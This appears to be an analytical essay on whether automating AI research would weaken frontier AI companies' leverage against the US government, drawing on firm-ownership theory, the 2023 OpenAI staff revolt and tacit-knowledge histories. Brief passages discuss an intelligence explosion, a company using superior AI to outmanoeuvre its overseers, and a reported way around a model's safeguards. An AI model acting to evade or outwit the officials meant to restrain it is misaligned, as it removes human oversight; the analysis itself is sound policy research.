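# How automating AI research could shift power between AI developers and the state

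## What AI developers and governments need from each other

Frontier AI developers, often called laboratories, are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* counts three or four in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The state owns none of them. The government wants their systems for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and it controls many things the companies cannot do without.

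In February 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War had a public dispute over how the government could use Claude. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. But the department does not build frontier models, and the people who know how to build the next Claude are Anthropic employees who can resign.

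AI systems do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. If they come to do most of it, AI companies might lose their leverage over the government, because it would no longer matter much whether their human researchers stayed. Or the companies might get so far ahead so early that no government could catch up.

### What it takes to build a frontier system

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, much of the daily work of AI research is software engineering, such as speeding up complicated programs, running experiments on how to train a model, and writing the interfaces through which people use it. Most of the gains are small, but they add up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that together they improve what a laboratory gets out of the same hardware roughly fourfold each year.

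The people who do this work also have tacit know-how, practical knowledge that they have not written down and perhaps could not. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, describes staff choosing training settings partly on instinct, and training runs that disappoint for reasons nobody can find without a long investigation. Money alone does not seem to buy this knowledge. Meta hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard still did not count it among the top American laboratories.

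Most of the compute (chips and data centres) that developers use to train, test and run their systems belongs to other companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI has since begun to estimate who uses chips as well as who owns them, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some developers, such as Google, both own and use chips, while others, such as Anthropic, rent them.

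How much computing power Anthropic rents became clearer on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists the firms Anthropic relies on for computing infrastructure as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which in turn rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

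Investors supply the money. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its compute commitments are much larger, at roughly $800 billion by the commentator Zvi's estimate in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Future customers and investors will have to cover the difference.

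AI developers get training data partly from the open internet and partly from their own users, whose requests and corrections help train the next model. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around the shortage by training models on the models' own attempts, which a computer can check.

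AI developers also need electricity and permits, and the state is one of the suppliers. A data centre needs a grid connection or its own gas turbines, so grid operators and permitting bodies can speed up or delay a project. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres had "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) points out that laboratories also want government help with chips, public contracts and access to foreign markets. According to jhallard, a meaningful share of their staff also live in the country on visas.

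In return, the government needs more than a copy of a trained system's model weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. jhallard argues that such a copy trails the best commercial models within a quarter and may trail what hobbyists run at home within a year. An old model will do for some military purposes, but for cyber operations, where a small advantage counts, the government needs a supply of new models and people who can make them work. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model in early June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and The Cairo Review describes Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

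### Leverage and outside options

Leverage is what one side can make the other lose by withholding its cooperation. It depends largely on the other side's outside option, which is what that side can still achieve if the two reach no agreement. For example, a government department may want a laboratory to lift a restriction on its model. If a rival sells something nearly as good, the department loses little when the laboratory refuses. If no rival comes close, the department loses much more, and the laboratory can hold out for better terms. Economists treat such dealings as a bargaining problem, in which each side's share depends partly on what it could get alone.

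Similarly, a delayed permit hurts a company less if it can build somewhere else. The same reasoning applies most strongly to researchers. California employers cannot bind them with non-compete agreements, rival laboratories bid for them, and according to jhallard, a surprising fraction of the core people already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A government has much less to threaten such people with than it has for their employers, unless they need a visa.

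### Owning, stopping, directing, running

Debates about "nationalising" AI run together four kinds of power which can belong to four different parties.

Owning shares in a laboratory would give the government a claim on its profits and any votes the shares carry. In June 2026, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories, having already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), makes a bolder proposal. But shares may not bring control. Each share that Anthropic sells to the public carries one vote, while a single special share, held by a company whose members are the seven founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

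A chip supplier, cloud company or regulator could stop an AI laboratory, because doing so requires only control over one input the laboratory cannot replace, or the legal power to forbid a release. The US government did this in a limited way in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

Directing a laboratory, which means deciding what it builds and how its systems behave, is harder. jhallard imagines the Department of War winning access to Anthropic's newest model and finding that it refuses certain military tasks because Anthropic trained the refusals into the weights. The department then has to demand a model that does not yet exist and that its officials cannot specify in technical terms. A court order might get that model built, but not quickly or by people doing their best work.

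Running an AI laboratory means being able to keep producing frontier systems. A government could own the laboratory's shares, appoint its board and have the power to shut its systems down, and still lack that ability. In what jhallard calls a thought experiment, key staff leave, the rest slow down, investors and customers follow the talent, and officials end up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals. This result depends on the premise that nobody can replace the people who leave, which automation might make false.

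### Who "the laboratory" is

A laboratory includes at least four groups that want different things, though this report has so far treated it as a single actor.

Staff at AI developers have shown that they will act independently of their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that the signatories came from all the major Western laboratories and included chief scientists and cofounders, so some of them were also management. Anthropic as a company, however, has been more guarded. Zvi reads its prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone, and as a business plan that depends on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI.

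Executives can direct the whole organisation, and they are the easiest people in it for a state to pressure. Officials can replace a chief executive through the board, open an investigation or threaten personal liability. These methods don't work well on several hundred researchers at once.

Anthropic's shareholders provide capital but have little say in how the company is run. Apart from the founders' special share, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the majority of the board. Employees other than the founders can vote their shares only on a narrow set of issues. By Zvi's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the founders' share lapses after a 450-day transition. Public investors joined this arrangement when the company went public, which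 Zvi's *AI #195* recorded that day.

The cloud companies sell Anthropic its computing capacity and also compete with it through their own models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might favour their own models in pricing or in access to compute. They can also go to the government directly, as Amazon's cloud division reportedly did when it alerted US officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that control over releases may end up divided between laboratories, cloud providers and governments.

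### Who "the state" is

The state is not unified either. jhallard assumes that a government will find a way to get what it wants once the stakes are high enough, by rewriting the law if it has to. That may be true in an emergency that unites the branches of government, but it is an unreliable assumption when they are divided, as they currently are over AI.

The president opposes binding rules. His executive order of June 2026 rejected a licensing system and asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Congress may want more after the midterm elections, which gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But as Rob Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the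 Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be pretty hard to achieve at the present level of concern.

Some commentators argue that forcing a developer to change its model's behaviour would raise new constitutional questions, and an outright government takeover would add disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property. A company that loses a lawsuit over either action may still gain from the delay, because models become outdated quickly.

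Finally, a security agency that relies on a model for its operations wants guaranteed access to it, which can conflict with another agency's wish to restrict the same model. In the Fable 5 episode, nobody had established authority to decide. According to the Cairo Review, White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and the laboratories appear to have improvised.

### Three stages of automation

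"Automated AI research" can mean anything from a coding assistant to a company without researchers, and the balance of power depends on how much of the research is automated. Hyperdimensional describes a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to known methods and 200 look for new ones.

In the first stage, AI assists by writing code, finding errors and summarising results, while people choose the experiments and judge the outcomes. All 1,000 people still have work to do and each gets more done, so a mass resignation would stop the research.

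In the second stage, AI does most of the work, including running experiments from start to finish, and the 800 are no longer needed for much of what they did. People still propose the unusual ideas and argue over which projects deserve the compute, which is partly office politics and harder to automate than coding. Nobody knows how many such people a laboratory would need. jhallard can imagine a last 50 who keep enormous leverage because nothing can replace their judgement.

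In the third stage, AI does all the research, including choosing directions and judging results. Developers could then run as many copies of an automated researcher, a system that can do a human researcher's whole job, as their hardware allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. People might still supervise, but the work would no longer depend on their skill.

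By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies, but people still set the research priorities. This places the companies somewhere past the start of the first stage.

### Two rival theses

The erosion thesis holds that automating research will weaken laboratories' ability to resist governments. Laboratories can resist today because they depend on researchers who can quit if the state pushes too hard. Automation moves those researchers' skills into AI systems, which cannot resign and which run on hardware in known places. Decisions become concentrated in a small group of executives, and governments have long experience of handling executives. In jhallard's comparison, a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under pressure, while one that depends on 15 executives and an automated research operation is much like a defence contractor.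 The state can therefore wait until the staff matter less, then take control of a laboratory that still works, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* shares the premise that the more a firm automates, the easier it may be to seize. Power then passes to whoever controls the chips, the facilities and the weights, which could be the state.

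The head-start thesis holds that a company, rather than a state, will be the first to gain a vast advantage from automating AI research, and that it will do so before any government has acted. Developers use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and they hold the best data on how AI research is done, so they automate their own work first. Better systems then speed up the development of still better ones. If this happens fast enough, it becomes an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Outsiders might not notice it beginning, because the staff who could have warned a journalist or a regulator are fewer or less involved in the main research. Automated logging and incident reporting can also leave boards and auditors knowing only what a few leaders choose to pass on. Meanwhile, legislation moves at its usual speed. Chan and colleagues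 argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that a company with secret access to far better systems might use them to persuade or outmanoeuvre the officials meant to restrain it. They have the same worry about states.

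## Why scarce researchers give a laboratory leverage

The erosion thesis assumes that a laboratory draws power from researchers whom neither an owner nor a government can simply seize. Officials with a court order can take over a data centre, but they cannot make the laboratory's researchers think hard about the next training run. The economist Ronald Coase raised the general problem in 1937, when he asked why some business takes place inside firms and some through the market. In the 1980s, other economists built on his work with a theory of what owning a firm's assets gives the owner.

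### What ownership gives an owner

No contract covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) describe a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no clause about another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print one. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide how an asset is used when no contract settles the matter a residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding that right. They add that an owner keeps only those rights which "the government or some other party has not taken by force".

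The right is valuable because it improves its holder's position if talks fail. A printer who owns the press can refuse the second run, so the publisher has to offer him part of the extra profit. Grossman and Hart assume that each side ends up with what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Under this rule, owning more assets strengthens a party only by raising what it would get without a deal.

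They also assume, in a footnote, that using the right of control takes no special skill. The owner can tell a subordinate what to do, and because many subordinates are available, none of them can refuse or bargain over terms. This assumption is reasonable for a printing press, but much less so for a frontier laboratory, where the staff's tacit know-how is hard to replace. A government that seized a laboratory would gain the right to decide what to train next, but it would still need staff who could refuse to work for it.

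*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to employees. It treated ownership as a single right, to exclude others from using an asset, and showed that this right gives the owner some indirect power over people. A researcher who can do her work only on the company's chips has a reason to please whoever controls access to them. An owner can also dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The Department of War was in the customer's position when it fell out with Anthropic.

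Hart and Moore's main example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine for which only one tycoon would pay 240. The parties cannot fix the price beforehand, so they bargain after the chef has learned it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon, and each of the three gets 80. The chef foresees that this won't cover the cost of learning the cuisine, and so doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper, so they get 120 each, which is enough to cover the chef's cost.

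So who owns an asset affects how much effort people put into skills that are useful only with that asset. After a state takeover, researchers might stop building skills specific to their laboratory, which could then lose some of its know-how before anyone resigned. But they would hold back only if they expected the government to treat them worse than the company had, for example by cancelling their shares. A change of owner can also leave workers better off. In the yacht example, the chef does better when the customer owns the yacht, because there is one fewer party to pay.

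Few researchers are individually irreplaceable. More commonly, they belong to what Hart and Moore call a "key group", where an asset makes anyone's skills more productive only if more than half of the group works with it. A laboratory can survive a steady trickle of resignations, but perhaps not the loss of most of its research staff in a week. If it can't, researchers have much more leverage together than separately.

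### Power without ownership

People can also have power over a firm whose assets they do not own. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by Rajan and Zingales, gives the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When investors tried to cut his pay, he left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors still owned the agency but had lost a sizeable part of what had made it valuable. Saatchi's colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

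*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) sets out the underlying theory. It argues that a firm can give people power by regulating their access to critical resources, where access means the chance to work with a machine, an idea or a person that the business depends on. Access can motivate people better than ownership does, because it gives them power only if they become good at using the resource, whereas an owner keeps a machine even if he never learns to use it well. At a laboratory, a new researcher gets access to chips, code and unpublished results, and becomes valuable by specialising in them. The researcher keeps that skill even if the company later withdraws the access.

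Owners can try to keep such people from leaving by giving them shares that they receive only after staying for some years, or by innovating so fast that whatever a departing group takes is obsolete by the time it has rebuilt an organisation. Rajan and Zingales think that Saatchi's directors should have involved themselves much earlier in who reported to whom and who saw which clients. A government that wanted more than legal title to a laboratory would have to start taking similar steps well before any confrontation.

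Researchers can also stay and put in less effort. Foss and Foss (1999) argue that ownership is more than residual control, and that people may capture some control rights because those rights are costly to measure and enforce. An official who cannot tell a careful experiment from a careless one can order an experiment, but the researcher largely determines its quality.

### A worked bargain

Grossman and Hart's sharing rule gives a way to quantify the effect of automation. Suppose a project is worth 100 if the research staff and the holder of the assets (chips, facilities and model weights) work together. If they part, the asset holder can make 10 alone and the staff can make 20 elsewhere. Cooperation therefore adds 70, which the two sides split equally. The asset holder gets 45 (10 plus 35) and the staff get 55 (20 plus 35).

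If AI systems can do nearly all of the research, the asset holder alone can make 90 and the staff alone only 5. Cooperation adds 5, so the asset holder gets 92.5 and the staff 7.5. The table gives these two cases and two others, one in which rivals bid for the staff and one in which the asset holder can replace some of them.

| Situation | Asset holder alone | Staff alone | Asset holder's share | Staff's share |
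|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Rivals bid for the staff | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Some staff are replaceable | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| After automation | 90 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |

The figures are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them. If the staff walk out, the asset holder loses 35 (45 minus 10) before automation but only 2.5 after it. Of the asset holder's total gain of 47.5, 40 comes from being able to carry on without the staff and only 7.5 from their poorer prospects elsewhere. Whether the research can continue after people leave therefore matters more than the job market.

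High pay is an unreliable sign of leverage for the same reason. If automation also raised the project's total value to 1,000, and the asset holder could get 900 without the staff and the staff 50 without the asset holder, the staff would receive 75, up from 55. But a walkout would reduce the asset holder's share only from 925 to 900.

A government that seized the assets would take over the asset holder's side of this bargain. Before automation, it would get 45 if the staff cooperated and 10 if they all left. After automation, it would get 92.5 with them and 90 without. Automation therefore gives the state more reason to seize the assets, but it raises their value just as much for any other holder, such as the laboratory's executives or a cloud company.

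The yacht example can cover all three parties if the company owns the yacht, the researchers are the chef, and the government is the only customer. While all three are needed, each gets 80 of the 240. If AI systems replace the researchers, the company and the government get 120 each, and a company with other customers would get more. The government gets the full 240 only if it also takes the company's assets and can replace its managers.

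### The revolt at OpenAI

The best test of staff power at a frontier laboratory came in November 2023, though staff faced a board of directors rather than a state. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. On Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. The same day, Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied it with hardware, promised to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him in a new research subsidiary.

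OpenAI employees wrote to the board that they would quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Around 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

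The board at first held out, and a person close to the talks said it was prepared to test whether people would really leave. It gave way on Tuesday night. Altman came back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. Until then the directors had kept all the formal powers they had on Friday, including the power to hire, fire and set the company's direction, but if 97 percent of the employees had left, few people would have remained to carry out the board's decisions.

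The board also faced pressure from outside the company. Investors explored legal action, customers began talking to Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Microsoft's chief executive said he would back Altman wherever he worked. It is impossible to know how the board would have responded to the staff's letter alone, but much of the outside pressure came from the prospect that the staff would leave. The investors took up the employees' demands, and the customers wanted a second supplier in case OpenAI collapsed.

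The threat was also weaker than it looked. A former employee told Business Insider that it was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, adds that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. Employees also had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the sale was almost certain not to go ahead without Altman.

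Grossman and Hart assume that each side knows how well the other would do without a deal, but OpenAI's directors did not know this. They gave in to a threat that many of the employees who made it hoped never to carry out. A government might be better able to refuse and see whether such a threat is real, since it can wait longer than a company that is losing customers every day.

The shares gave employees a reason to stay at OpenAI and, when the board put the shares' value at risk, a reason to rebel together. A state takeover that wiped out the shares would probably provoke a similar reaction. If the state instead bought them at a generous price, employees might not rebel, and many would be rich enough to retire.

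Microsoft's offer also mattered, because researchers who leave without access to chips cannot do much frontier research. Microsoft could offer them chips, jobs and their old colleagues together. In a conflict with the US government, a company making such an offer would have to consider its own contracts and permits, and might stay out. The revolt is therefore good evidence that researchers can defeat a laboratory's legal controllers, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a state.

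### What money could buy

Employers' bids also show how scarce these researchers are. During the OpenAI crisis, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce publicly asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries. In June 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta, a competitor, look desperate, but the packages Meta did pay were also very large.

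This hiring had not put Meta among the leaders by early 2026. One explanation, from Rajan and Zingales' theory, is that researchers are most productive with the colleagues, code and habits they have built their skills around. Meta hired people from several companies, so they had to adapt to new ones. The founders of Anthropic, by contrast, left OpenAI as a group and had a frontier laboratory within a few years, although they started when the necessary chips cost much less.

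Meta's experience could have other explanations, since the new team had worked together for less than a year by then and a large company can waste good researchers in many ways. Still, Meta had money and chips and was willing to pay almost anything, and it could not reach the front of the field in a few months. A government with an equally large budget should not expect to do it faster.

### Refusing the government's work

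OpenAI's employees fought over who would run their company. Staff have had mixed success in disputes over military work, which bear more directly on the relationship with the state.

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter, about a dozen resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The staff had changed what their employer did, but the Pentagon was able to replace Google and continued the programme with other contractors.

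The same difficulty arose in early 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They declared "We Will Not Be Divided", but their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A refusal at one laboratory has little effect on the government if another accepts the work, so researchers would have to refuse at every company able to supply a capability to deprive the government of it.

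"Pacing the Frontier", a staff statement published on 28 July 2026, shows that researchers at rival companies can at least organise together. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A copy of the first day's list posted online (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

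However, the signatories were not refusing to do anything. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now, but wanted Washington to help create the means of doing so later, because competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes them as saying that society may need "the option to buy time".

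Here the researchers wanted the government's help to slow the whole industry. They may be able to stop one laboratory by leaving it, but that doesn't slow the industry if its rivals carry on. Some of their employers held similar views. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, and Altman said that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The 1,324 signatures therefore don't all represent potential resistance to Washington.

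The signatories also disagreed about what should follow, as comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Although the signatories agreed to ask for the option of pacing research, they might well split over a government order to use it.

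Nearly a quarter of the people on the first day's list, 267 of 1,134, signed anonymously. They may have had various reasons, such as disliking publicity, but it is hard to be confident that people who withheld their names from a statement signed by leading figures in their own industry would openly defy a government.

### Could the government get the people anyway?

A government could try to hire researchers instead of seizing them. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at around $200,000, a small fraction of what the leading laboratories pay, but some people would accept less money to serve their country or work on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers to test models and study their risks, but building a frontier model takes a much larger team and a great deal of compute.

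Contracts avoid the salary limits, because the company pays the researchers and the government pays the company. This is how Anthropic engineers came to work inside the National Security Agency. But a contractor keeps its residual rights, so the government has to bargain again whenever it wants something the contract does not cover. The company therefore keeps much of its leverage, which depends on how well it retains researchers the government cannot find elsewhere.

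Divisions among the staff are a more serious objection. In Hart and Moore's terms, a government would need to win over only a majority of a key group, and it could offer money to some, visas to others and a sense of national purpose to those who already favour defence work. OpenAI's 97 percent is a poor guide here, because nearly all the employees stood to lose financially from the board's decision, whereas a dispute about surveillance or weapons would divide staff by conviction. But persuading half the researchers to stay would not guarantee their best work, and a government in a race with China might not want to settle for a laboratory at half strength.

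Rival companies can also hire a laboratory's researchers. In the second row of the table, rivals' bids raise the staff's share from 55 to 75 and cut the asset holder's from 45 to 25, so the researchers gain leverage at their employer's expense. A laboratory can use its staff's scarcity in dealing with a government only while they stay and broadly support its position. If they move to a rival that is happy to serve the government, the state may lose a few months while they settle in, but the original laboratory loses much of its bargaining power. The government would have more to fear if they joined a company that also refused to serve it, moved to another country, or stopped working on AI altogether.

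## Whether AI systems can carry a laboratory's tacit know-how

The erosion thesis also assumes that researchers' knowledge will pass into systems that someone else can copy or seize. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how practical knowledge moves between groups, and their findings suggest that it is hard to acquire without the people who have it.

### What makes know-how tacit

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist cannot state the rule that keeps her upright, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in which tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words or symbols. Explicit knowledge can be put into that form, so people can store and copy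 it without meeting anyone.

Some tacit know-how is unwritten only because nobody had the time or a reason to write it down, such as why a team stopped using a certain dataset. An employee could record this in an afternoon. Other know-how comes only with practice, such as a surgeon's touch or an engineer's sense that a graph looks wrong.

Practical knowledge can also belong to a group. Collins and Evans distinguish the bodily skill of building and handling equipment from collective tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*. Taber (2013), reviewing an earlier book by Harry Collins, explains that collective knowledge resides in a society and that individuals draw on it by taking part in that society. An example is knowing which of this year's surprising results other specialists believe.

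### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure, but at high pressure the electrical discharge tended to break down into sparks. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 but kept its "TEA laser" secret until early 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build one reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had played a part in the transfer. The laser suited his study because it was small and fairly cheap, and because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

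Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built a laser himself, and they failed both times.

Secrecy explains part of this. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer other information. Even complete openness would not have been enough, because people with working lasers often did not know which features mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which researchers had thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape needed very precise machining, which one group found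 impossible. But a British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins chose a new experimental field, where he expected tacit knowledge to be unusually visible, so we cannot infer from his cases how often it blocks copying elsewhere. After failing to build a laser, one British laboratory got around the problem by buying a finished one from a manufacturer, which let it use the beam without learning to build the device.

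### Copying a bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments badly wanted to copy them and could spend enormous sums. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the first atomic bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff, and the record of how other countries acquired the bomb.

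The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, the two sociologists recalled in The Independent. The first plans had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the study. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at the same instant.

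Nuclear weapons designers interviewed decades later said that even their best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and that they needed judgement to know when to trust the programs. They said a new designer took five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found that he couldn't. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their judgement, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that it mattered.

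The table shows how long five countries took, and what each had to begin with.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nuclear physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed diagram and description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of Los Alamos and a manual they wrote from memory |
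| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on fissile material but not on bomb design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no bomb design |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet team's leader asked for 70 people for his design centre but needed many times that number. He later said his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The British had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, but they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

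These durations exaggerate the effect of missing know-how, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq's programme gives some idea of the limits of equipment. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. It still had no bomb in 1991, partly because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and partly because Iraq was short of skilled staff.

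### What these cases predict for AI

If AI follows the same pattern, a government that had a laboratory's papers, code and weights, but nobody who had trained a frontier model, would have to repeat many of the laboratory's experiments and might take years to produce a successor. A few defectors would help less than the government hoped. It would do better once it had an experienced organisation of its own. In the nuclear case, three of the four countries that developed a hydrogen bomb after the United States moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had.

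The pattern may not hold, because software differs from hardware. Materials and workmanship vary, so weapons designers could never be sure that two warheads built to one design were the same, whereas two copies of a weights file are identical. AI researchers can also test many ideas quickly at small scale, although Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can take three months or more. On the other hand, the Soviet and British teams were copying a fixed design that was still worth having five years later, while an AI model that took five years to copy would be close to worthless.

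A more important difference is that an AI system can be copied along with its skills. Tacit knowledge is hard to copy when people hold it, because nobody can copy a person. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be separated from the agent that produced it, from implicit knowledge, which cannot. Engineers may not know how a model recognises a training run that is about to fail, but anyone who copies the model file gets that ability. Know-how can therefore remain tacit, in that nobody can state it, and still be easy to steal. The erosion thesis does not require researchers to write down everything they know, so long as models can learn it.

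### What is tacit in frontier AI work

Choosing which experiments to run is probably the best-known example of tacit know-how. A laboratory has far more ideas than it can test. Small experiments take little compute, but their results may not hold in a model many times larger, so researchers need a sense of which ones will. They often call this sense taste, and they develop it largely by predicting results incorrectly and learning from the mistakes.

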